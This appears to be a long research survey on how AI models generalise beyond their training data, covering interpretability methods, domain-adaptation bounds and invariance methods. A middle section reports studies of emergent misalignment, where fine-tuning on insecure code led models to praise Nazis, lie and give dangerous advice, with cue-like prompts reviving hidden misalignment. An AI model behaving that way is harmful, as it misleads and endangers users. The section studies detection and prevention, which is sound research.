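The strongest evidence that explanations can hold on very different inputs comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). The researchers trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, using only text. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, though the SAE's training data contained no images. The same feature was, on average, the most active one on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek.

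Another feature responded to a misspelt variable in Python code. The researchers thought it might represent errors in code generally, so they tested it on other inputs. The feature responded to similar errors in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

Interventions on features also worked in new contexts. In a conversation where the bridge feature would normally have been inactive, forcing it to ten times its usual maximum made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Increasing the code-error feature's activation made the model report an error in correct code.

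These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such features exist but not how common they are. Templeton and colleagues checked more carefully whether the concept was present when a feature was active than whether the feature was active whenever the concept was present. The "living room" feature was not always active when its concept was present. Claude had also been trained on images and many languages, so the inputs were new to the SAE but not to the model. The results show that an explanation can hold well beyond the data researchers used to find it, but not that it still holds on inputs unlike the model's own training data.

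### From one model to another

Researchers often study a small or public model hoping to learn about others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that it is unclear what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. Their mechanisms might do the same job, sit in the same place, appear at the same time in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space.

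Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, using nine random seeds for each size. In every size, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The timing was very similar across seeds, but the heads' positions varied much more. A finding such as "models of this kind develop previous-token heads early" may therefore carry over to another seed even when "the head is in layer 3" does not. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not show whether they play the same causal role in each model.

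Further training can also change what a feature does. In 2026, researchers found that SAEs trained on base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, reconstructed the activity of the corresponding chat models about as well. But the features responded to different inputs in the chat models, and for some these included harmful instructions. Labels written for the base models would therefore have carried over less well than the features themselves.

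### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for chance, it found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photos. Researchers can run a similar check on interpretability methods by applying them to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing for them to explain.

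*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) describes replacing an image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Two methods for highlighting the important parts of a photo kept producing the same pictures, so those pictures could not have reflected anything the network had learned. They could therefore hardly help predict how it would treat unfamiliar photos.

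*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this check into a statistical test. Researchers calculate a score for an explanation of the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and do the same for B random copies. If k of the copies score at least as high, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing at identifying whether a film review was positive, but not significantly better than probes on random copies. Presumably words like "terrible" remain readable after passing through random layers, so a probe can find them whether or not the network has learned anything about sentiment. However, probes for the locations of places did clearly better on the last layers of another model than on random ones.

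Passing this test shows that an explanation depends on what the network learned, but several incompatible explanations may pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network receives X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal parts, A and B. It outputs 1 if either part is 1. Ablating B leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that A alone produces it. Ablating A suggests the same of B. The explanations "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together" all match the network on every ordinary input. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple.

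Underspecification therefore affects explanations as well as models. If the copying were less exact and an unfamiliar input made A equal 0 and B equal 1, the network would output 1, but someone who accepted the "A alone" explanation would predict 0.

### Whether the argument is circular

Suppose a developer wants to use an explanation to vouch for a model on unfamiliar inputs. The developer argues that the model follows a rule g on familiar inputs, that g gives the right answers on the new ones, and that the model will therefore be right there too. The argument also needs the model to keep following g. If P_Q stands for probability under the new distribution, then

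P_Q(model is wrong) ≤ P_Q(g is wrong) + P_Q(model and g disagree)

because whenever the model is wrong, either g is wrong as well or the two disagree. People can sometimes settle the first term on the right by reasoning alone. The nesting rule, for example, is correct for every string of brackets. But the second term concerns the model's behaviour on the new inputs, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal in the first place.

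The charge of circularity is fair if the only evidence for the second term is that g matches the model on familiar inputs. Friedman's stand-ins also matched on familiar inputs. Comparing outputs on new inputs makes little use of the explanation either, because if g is known to be correct, checking whether the model agrees with it is an ordinary accuracy test with g as the answer key.

Researchers can rule out some explanations by intervening inside the model. In the example with A and B, a researcher can set A to 1 while X is 0. The network then outputs 1, which rules out "B alone", and the same intervention on B rules out "A alone". No ordinary input makes A and B differ, so these interventions show how the network would behave if they did, before the researcher encounters such a case. Each added intervention either reduces the number of explanations that fit exactly or leaves it unchanged.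 It is obvious which interventions to try in this tiny network, but in a large one, whose backup pathways may become active only in certain contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the explanations.

Researchers can also check, without knowing the right answers, whether a model uses its usual mechanism on new inputs. This is useful when the answers are hard to get, as with skin photos from a new clinic that would each need a biopsy. Counterfactual simulation already does something similar for single prompts, though it can miss errors that the usual mechanism produces.

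The argument has an additional premise, that the explanation still holds on the new inputs, so it is not inherently circular. How well researchers can check this premise depends on what they know about those inputs. If they have a sample from the new setting, they can test the premise directly. If they know only what kind of change to expect, they can construct examples, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with French. If nobody has anticipated the situation, there is nothing to sample, and the premise remains an assumption unless someone can prove it from the model's weights.

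## Using knowledge of a model's internals to change how it generalises

Improving a model takes less understanding than vouching for it. Disabling a cow classifier's grass detector might help the classifier even if nobody knows how the rest of the network works, and testing it on photos of cows on beaches would show whether it had. Knowledge of the internals matters most when nobody has such photos, because the training data then don't determine which rule is right.

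### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Sam Marks had already helped to develop the method he suggests, in which people choose which features a classifier keeps. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the internal activity of the small language model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a rule based on gender fitted as well as one based on profession. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

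Their procedure is called SHIFT, and it has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training data would change if each SAE feature were set to zero, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. Read the texts on which each feature is most active, and judge whether it has anything to do with the task. Marks and colleagues rejected 55 features, including some that promote words associated with women.
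3. Set the rejected features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same biased data.

| Classifier | Gets the profession right | Answer matches gender | Gets the profession right in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After step 3 | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After step 4 | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

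The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time. The edited classifier came close to that, and did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, without any extra labelled biographies. SAE features often make poor probes on new kinds of data, but here they let people apply their knowledge that gender is not part of a profession. Individual neurons did not allow this, because people could interpret almost none of them.

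A person decides which features SHIFT removes, so it could in principle also remove a spurious feature that improves the ordinary test score, such as the ink marks around suspicious spots in skin photos. But Marks and colleagues built the bias into the data themselves, so they knew what to look for. Judging features would be harder in a task where nobody is sure what is relevant.

The spurious feature may also be missing from the SAE, as Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026). A more specialised SAE can help. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), one such SAE raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. However, the features to remove were chosen using balanced labelled data, so the result doesn't show that people would have chosen them correctly.

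### Choosing among equally accurate networks

Editing is unnecessary if some of the available networks already follow the intended rule. Cybiński, Płodzień and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing out-of-distribution generalization of neural networks*, tried to recognise such networks in a problem from quantum physics. The system is a chain of paired sites in which a particle can hop within a pair, with strength v, or to the next pair, with strength w. If v is smaller than w, the chain is in a "topological" phase, which has states concentrated at the two ends. These edge states disappear when v is larger than w.

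Cybiński and colleagues trained 100 networks to identify the phase of perfectly regular chains, varying only the random starting weights. They then tested the networks on disordered chains, whose hopping strengths varied at random.

| | 5 networks that generalised well | 95 networks that generalised poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on new regular chains | 95.5% | 97% |
| Average accuracy on disordered chains | 84% | 55% |

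Ordinary test scores therefore did not help find the five good networks. Cybiński and colleagues instead used heat maps that highlight the parts of the input that contribute most to an answer. Most networks ignored the edge states and relied on other states, which indicate the phase in regular chains but not in disordered ones. Networks that focused on the edge states were more likely to generalise.

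The pattern had exceptions in both directions. One network focused on the edge states and classified only 52.3% of the disordered chains correctly, while another largely ignored them and classified 91.7% correctly. A second method distinguished the two networks: in the better one, slightly disordered chains produced internal activity similar to that of regular chains in the same phase, while in the worse one they formed a separate group. This check requires examples of disordered chains, but not their correct labels.

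The abstract says that choosing a network this way can "ensure" better generalisation, which is too strong. The heat maps make it more likely that the chosen network will generalise well, and the second method is persuasive for the two networks used to illustrate it. Physicists also knew beforehand that edge states were the right feature to look for. Changing the data helped too. When Cybiński and colleagues added slightly disordered chains to the training set, 22 of 100 networks generalised well. The other 78 did not, so a developer would still have reason to inspect the networks after improving the data.

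### Bad behaviour that spreads from a narrow lesson

Language models provide a more demanding test. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mentions praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice.

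This is called emergent misalignment, where misalignment means harmful or malicious behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but framed as educational.

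Underspecification helps explain why this can happen. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and a broad one, "act like a malicious assistant". The two rules differ only on other kinds of request, which the fine-tuning data don't contain.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the broad rule inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features, ran the model on 44 prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misbehave and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models misbehave less.

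The strongest of these was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens this imitation, because it makes bad answers more likely, and the model also takes on the rest of the characters' behaviour.

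The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning that an ordinary test would have missed. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Even mild misalignment appeared only when 75% of the data was insecure.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding one feature to a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Conversely, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25% in a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

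Human judgement helped here, as it did in SHIFT. Vetter and colleagues chose promising features by reading their descriptions, and a fifth of these could cause misalignment, compared with almost none of the features picked at random from the same pool. But the features best at causing misalignment were not always good at reversing it, and some worked for one kind of fine-tuning data but not another.

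### Blocking the change during training

Steering a finished model doesn't remove the misalignment from its weights, so it has to be applied whenever the model is used. Among the other defences that Vetter and colleagues list is concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt and colleagues, which acts during training. Researchers find the direction that represents an unwanted concept and remove it from the model's activity while they fine-tune, so that training has to fit the data in some other way. If h is the activity and u is a direction of length 1, the model continues with

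h′ = h − (h · u) u

For example, if the activity is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

Nadaf tested an intervention of this kind on a 14-billion-parameter model. To find the unwanted directions, he compared the model's internal activity as it processed the same answers after an introduction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

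The model also stopped showing the narrow behaviour it had been fine-tuned on, with its score for that behaviour falling from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf notes that this score is not independent of the main result, because both are based on the same alignment ratings. A developer who wanted to keep nothing from the fine-tuning could skip it, so the experiment is better evidence that these directions are needed for misalignment to form than that blocking them is a practical remedy. Removing the directions only when the fine-tuned model was generating answers eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

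Persona vectors offer another way to intervene. To compute one for "evil", researchers take a model's average activity when it answers questions under an instruction to be evil, then subtract its average activity when it answers them under an instruction to be helpful. To prevent fine-tuning from making the model evil, preventive steering adds this vector to the model's activity during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model does not have to shift in that direction itself to fit the data.

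Suppose, as a simplification, that fitting some bad data takes 5 units of activity in the evil direction. If researchers add all 5, the weights don't have to supply any, and none remain when the researchers stop adding them. If the researchers subtract 3 units, the weights have to supply 8. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that fits this picture. Steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, though they ran each condition only once.

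### Changing the data instead

One objection is that better data can change how a model generalises without any knowledge of its internals. Wang and colleagues themselves found that fine-tuning their misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5%.

The best direct comparison is by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four harmful datasets with different safeguards. One safeguard was preventive steering. Another was to mix in 5% of harmless examples, either at random or by choosing those that misaligned models predict much less well than an aligned model does. A third was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to misbehave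 to the training prompts and leaves it out in use. For the dataset of bad medical advice, the results were:

| Safeguard | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 11.21% | 51.73% |
| Preventive steering | 0.17% | 1.88% | 29.67% |
| Random harmless examples | 4.42% | 13.33% | 52.00% |
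| Selected harmless examples | 1.48% | 10.62% | 52.35% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.75% | 4.75% | 52.47% |

The last column measures whether the model still learns what it is trained on. A high figure is good here, because a safeguard that stops the model from learning this might also stop it from learning something useful.

Preventive steering reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6% across the four datasets, and selected examples reduced it by 94.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference means little. Steering produced more coherent answers than selected examples did, but it interfered more with the narrow lesson. It did no harm when the model was fine-tuned on harmless example answers, but it failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems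 from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at the same strength as in the other experiments, accuracy fell to 38%, while mixing in harmless examples preserved the improvement.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that carefully selected data is currently the best option, mainly because steering can limit what a model learns. The difference in compute matters less, since calculating a persona vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

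Changing the data or the prompts is harder when developers don't know what is wrong. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate restaurant reviews using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance were always positive and the others never were, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and an instruction about the wrong feature did much worse. Developers therefore had to know about the ambiance problem in advance, whereas with SHIFT they would only have to recognise it in a list of features. This is probably the best argument for looking inside the model even when data-based methods perform equally well.

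### Misalignment that returns on cue

Data-based fixes can also look more successful than they are. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%.

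Fine-tuning on helpful conversations after the insecure code did not solve the problem either, since code-related cues could still trigger misalignment after 10,000 examples. The near-zero misalignment rates that Wang and colleagues achieved with 120 examples may therefore be less reassuring than they seem. With inoculation prompting, harmless instructions that merely resembled the training instruction could also trigger misalignment, even some with the opposite meaning. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that such triggers had less effect when the training data also included self-reports by the model.

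Editing a model's internals can still leave hidden triggers. Nadaf removed the persona directions from some of a misaligned model's weights, but a trigger prompt still brought the misalignment back. The comparison by Kaczér and colleagues does not show whether preventive steering leaves fewer hidden triggers than adding data does.

An intervention that works on one model may not work on another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions associated with misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment, whereas removing the medical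 model's own direction reduced it.

They did find a pattern that held more widely. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's activity on each test prompt resembled its activity on the fine-tuning data. The closer the resemblance, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with rank correlations averaging 0.73 in strength across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This could help developers decide where to test first, but they could not conclude that a prompt is safe because the resemblance is low. Successful interventions have the same limitation. They show that changing a particular feature changes behaviour in the cases tested, but the next model or dataset needs a new test.

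## What an out-of-distribution guarantee says and what it must assume

A guarantee is meant to cover untested cases, so it needs assumptions that connect them to the tested ones. How strong those assumptions must be depends on what is guaranteed.

### Four kinds of guarantee

| Kind | What it limits | Example for a cow classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | The expected error on one stated distribution | It mislabels at most 5% of photos from a particular beach |
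| Worst case over distributions | The expected error on every distribution in a stated set | It mislabels at most 5% of photos from any country |
| Worst case over inputs | The error on each input in a stated set | Brightening a given photo by up to 10% never changes its label |
| Rare failures | The chance of a serious failure | It mistakes a person for a cow at most once in a million photos |

A low average can hide a rare group of inputs on which the model is always wrong. A worst case over distributions prevents this for any group that has its own distribution in the set. For a set 𝒬 of distributions, it limits

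max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

which is the expected loss on whichever distribution is worst for the model. If 𝒬 contains every possible distribution over some collection of inputs, it includes those that put all their probability on a single input. The guarantee then becomes a worst case over inputs. Random tests can't establish that for an opaque model with more possible inputs than anyone could try, so it takes a proof about the model itself.

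### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests. If its chance of failing each test is p, the probability of passing them all is (1 − p)^10,000. This probability is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, and lower for any higher p. So about 3 in 10,000 is an upper bound on p with 95% confidence. In general, no failures in n tests gives a bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

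This is about 45 times tighter than the Hoeffding margin of 1.4 percentage points, but it may still be far too loose. If people use the model a billion times, the bound allows 300,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure would take three billion tests without a failure.

The bound also assumes that the inputs in testing and in use come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, but no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in testing and the same outputs still count as failures, the chance of failure is at most k times as high. For example, if a group that made up 0.1% of the test inputs later makes up half of all inputs, k is 500 and the bound rises from 0.03% to 15%. No finite k is large enough if the inputs in use include some that could not have occurred in testing.

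### A bound for a changed distribution

The best-known bound for a changed distribution doesn't need a limit on k. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a model h from some family of rules. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution in use, and L_P and L_Q the expected errors on each. Let h* be the rule in the family whose errors on P and Q have the smallest sum, and call that sum λ. Leaving out a margin for sampling, the bound is

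L_Q(h) ≤ L_P(h) + d/2 + λ

where d is a distance between the two distributions. To find it, take any two rules in the family and see how often they disagree on inputs from P and on inputs from Q. The largest difference between these rates, for any pair of rules, is d/2.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Whenever h is wrong in use, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So L_Q(h) is at most L_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on Q.
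2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most d/2 higher than their rate of disagreement on P.
3. On P, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most L_P(h) + L_P(h*).
4. Adding these up leaves L_P(h), d/2 and the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

If the model has a 2% error rate on the training distribution, d/2 is 5 percentage points and λ is 3 percentage points, its error rate in use is at most 10%.

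Developers can estimate d without labelled data, because it depends only on how often rules disagree. But the estimate may need a lot of unlabelled data. For linear rules with nine inputs, 10,000 unlabelled examples from each distribution leave a sampling margin of 57 percentage points in the bound, and a million from each reduce it to 7 points.

The bound is least helpful when the training data don't determine which rule is right. Suppose the family contains only the animal rule and the grass rule, and every new photo shows either a cow on a beach or an empty meadow. The animal rule is always right, so λ is zero. But the two rules agree on every training photo and disagree on every new one, so d/2 is 100 points, and the bound allows an error of 100%. No valid bound of this form could be lower, because it must also hold for the grass rule, which is wrong on every new photo. Removing the animal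 rule from the family would reduce d to zero but raise λ to 100%.

### The term that needs labels from the new setting

Nobody can calculate λ from training data, because one of its two terms is the error of h* in use, and measuring that requires correct labels from the new setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually takes at least some labelled data from that setting. A developer who has those labels may not need the bound, because an ordinary test on 10,000 labelled examples measures the model's error in use to within 1.4 percentage points, whatever d and λ are.

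People can still have good reasons to believe that λ is small. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter applied to a new user's email, in the hope that users mostly agree on what counts as spam. That hope is based on knowledge of email and people, and the training data can't confirm it for the new user.

A learning algorithm could also refuse to give an answer when the new inputs look too different from those in training. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) require the algorithm to accept the new inputs, with high probability, if they have the same distribution as the training inputs. Otherwise it may refuse, but if it accepts, its classifier must have a low error on the new inputs. One of their methods refuses if the averages of the input features, or of products of several features, differ too much between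 the training inputs and the new ones.

This method needs no assumption about the new inputs, but it needs one about the right answers. If a single rule in the family is correct in both settings, so that λ is zero, the error of an accepted classifier is at most the level the developer chose. Otherwise, the guaranteed error grows in proportion to λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid this. Their fast algorithms cover only simple families, such as linear rules and decision trees, and require training inputs from particular well-behaved distributions.

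Researchers are still tightening the other terms. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) showed in November that a different training objective removes the separate term for training error. Suppose the best rule in the family is wrong 5% of the time and nothing changes between training and use, so that λ is 10%. Apart from a small margin, the older guarantee allows an error of 15% and the new one 10%. The λ term remains because it is unavoidable in the worst case.

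### Why the data can't supply the assumption

The simplest argument that some assumption is necessary is known as "no free lunch". Suppose a learner must answer a yes-or-no question about inputs for which the training data don't determine the answers. Every possible set of correct answers has an opposite, with every yes and no swapped. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates on the two sets add up to 100%. Averaged over all possible sets, every learner therefore has an error rate of 50%, the same as random guessing.

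Answers in the real world may not be random, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that assumptions that sound reasonable can still be too weak for a guarantee. In one example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The model is trained only on odd-numbered points, where the right answer is always "no", and then used only on even-numbered points. The rules in the family are thresholds, which answer "yes" below some point and "no" above it.

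The odd and even points are so finely interleaved that d is close to zero. The relation between input and answer stays the same too, so this is a covariate shift. But the learner would receive the same data whether the right answer on the even points was "no" everywhere or "yes" everywhere. Its error rates on the even points in these two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The example lacks a small λ, because no threshold does well on both sets if the answer on the even points is "yes".

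In a similar example, λ is small and d is large. A small d and a small λ are enough together, as the bound shows, but neither is enough alone, even under covariate shift. This is surprising because developers often treat "the right answers haven't changed" as the main thing to check.

It also undermines the popular remedy of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose we train a threshold rule on numbers between 0 and 1, where the training answers are "yes" except between 0.97 and 0.99, and then use it only on inputs above 0.99. Ordinary training gives "no" for all of these inputs, because that gets only 1% of the training examples wrong. Reweighted training gives "yes". If the correct answers for these inputs are the same as in training, reweighting reduces the error from 100% to zero, but if they have flipped, it raises the error from zero to 100%. The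 training data can't determine which case holds, because they include no answers from the new setting.

More data helps only if it covers the same inputs. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* concludes that guarantees for covariate shift require either strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples. Yu and colleagues also treat limits on the type and size of the shift as necessary to the problem. Researchers have tried several ways of stating such limits.

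### Invariance across environments

One approach is to assume that whatever stays constant across several known settings will stay constant in new ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photos from two countries. If 80% of the cows in one country's photos and 90% in the other's stand in green pastures, the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape stays constant. Shuffling the two sets of photos together would discard the information about which link varies.

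In a simple example, a quantity X₁ causes Y, with some random noise, and Y causes X₂. When the noise has a variance of 10, the best linear prediction of Y is 0.09·X₁ + 0.91·X₂. When the variance is 20, it is 0.05·X₁ + 0.95·X₂. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both settings, and this is the kind of stable relationship the method looks for. A model that also uses X₂ is more accurate in training, but its error can grow without limit if something later changes X₂ without changing Y.

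Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features of the input such that the best final classifier based on them is the same in every training environment. The aim is a low worst-case error across a set of environments, including ones not seen in training. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a rule that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all of them, if there are enough training environments and they differ enough. The number of training environments needed grows with the number of input variables. They could not prove a similar theorem for non-linear models such as neural networks.

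They also tested the method on classifying handwritten digits as below five or not. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone could predict at most 75% of them correctly. They coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
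|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM gave up the extra accuracy that colour offered in training, and kept most of its accuracy when the colours reversed.

Later work was much less encouraging. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data in which some features vary between environments and others don't. In the linear case, IRM finds the intended rule if there are more environments than varying features, and otherwise relies on features that vary. In the non-linear case, some models satisfy IRM's criterion almost perfectly and behave almost exactly like the intended rule in training, but give the same answers as an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021)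 adds that the practical version of IRM can miss the intended invariance even in simple problems.

Two of IRM's four developers then compared it with other methods under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. With the same tuning procedure, none of eight specialised methods improved on the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point. On the coloured digits, they held out each of the three environments in turn and averaged the results. When they tuned both methods on data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. IRM led, by 70.2% to 58.5%, only when they tuned on data from the test environment, which a developer facing an unknown environment would not have.

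Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that each method assumes a different kind of invariance, and that nobody can test the assumption in advance. If the assumption is true and there are enough environments, it can provide a guarantee for unseen ones. But all the evidence for the assumption comes from environments people have already seen.

### A causal model of the task

A causal model describes which quantities go together and what would happen if somebody changed one of them. For example, a falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm. If somebody pushes the needle down by hand, a forecaster who knows only this correlation will still predict a storm, because they don't know that moving the needle has no effect on the weather.

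Researchers have long known that an accurate causal model is enough to adapt to such changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the converse. An agent here is anything that makes a decision from observations, such as a classifier, and its regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible decision-maker. If an agent has no regret under a large set of changes, such as fixing a variable at some value or adding noise to it, then its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects its success. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

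The proof finds the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose option A is better by 3 units after one change to the environment, and option B is better by 1 unit after another. If the first change happens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, the best choice switches from B to A as p rises past 1/4, where 3p = 1 − p. An observer who sees the switch at 1/4 can infer that the first difference is three times the second, and can recover the whole model from enough switching points of this kind.

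The theorem makes two demanding assumptions: the agent responds well to each change when it knows which change has occurred, and its decisions don't affect the environment. There are also exceptions in a few finely tuned environments. The theorem shows that an agent can't be guaranteed low regret under all these changes unless it contains the causal information, and ordinary training data often don't determine the direction of cause and effect. It doesn't provide a way to find out whether a given model will adapt well.

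The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions under many different changes and uses no information about the agent's internals. It therefore doesn't show that understanding a robust network is possible in principle, because the network may hold the same information in a form that nobody can read.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the idea to agents that take many actions in a row. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible and reachable, whose workings never change. The shift is therefore to new goals, not to a new environment. If an agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, its choices reveal the probability P of each outcome of an action, with an error of at most

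√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for an outcome with a probability of 50%, and at most 1.5 points for an outcome with a probability of 1%. The second limit is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could be this competent without knowing that the outcome is possible. This matters for safety because a rare outcome may be the dangerous one. Richens and colleagues also prove that competence does not imply any such model in agents that pursue only immediate results.

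Requiring the agent to do well at every goal is also unrealistic. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) observes that general agents perform unevenly, so it seeks guarantees for individual transitions between states.

### An algorithm that works at every length

Some theorems about transformers concern a narrower shift, from short inputs to longer ones. They assume that a single algorithm, of a kind a transformer can express, gives the right answer at every length. Comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets plausibly meets this assumption, because attention can average over a string of any length. Deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones is a standard example of a task the theorems don't cover.

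A simplified argument shows why such an assumption helps. Suppose the right rule takes k bits to write down. Only finitely many rules take at most k bits, and each wrong one fails on some string, so there is a length N such that every wrong one fails on some string of at most N symbols. A learner that sees all strings of up to N symbols and picks the shortest rule that fits them must pick a rule that is right at every length, because those strings rule out every wrong rule of at most k bits. The theorems for transformers use a different measure of complexity, but they also rely on a learner that prefers simple solutions.

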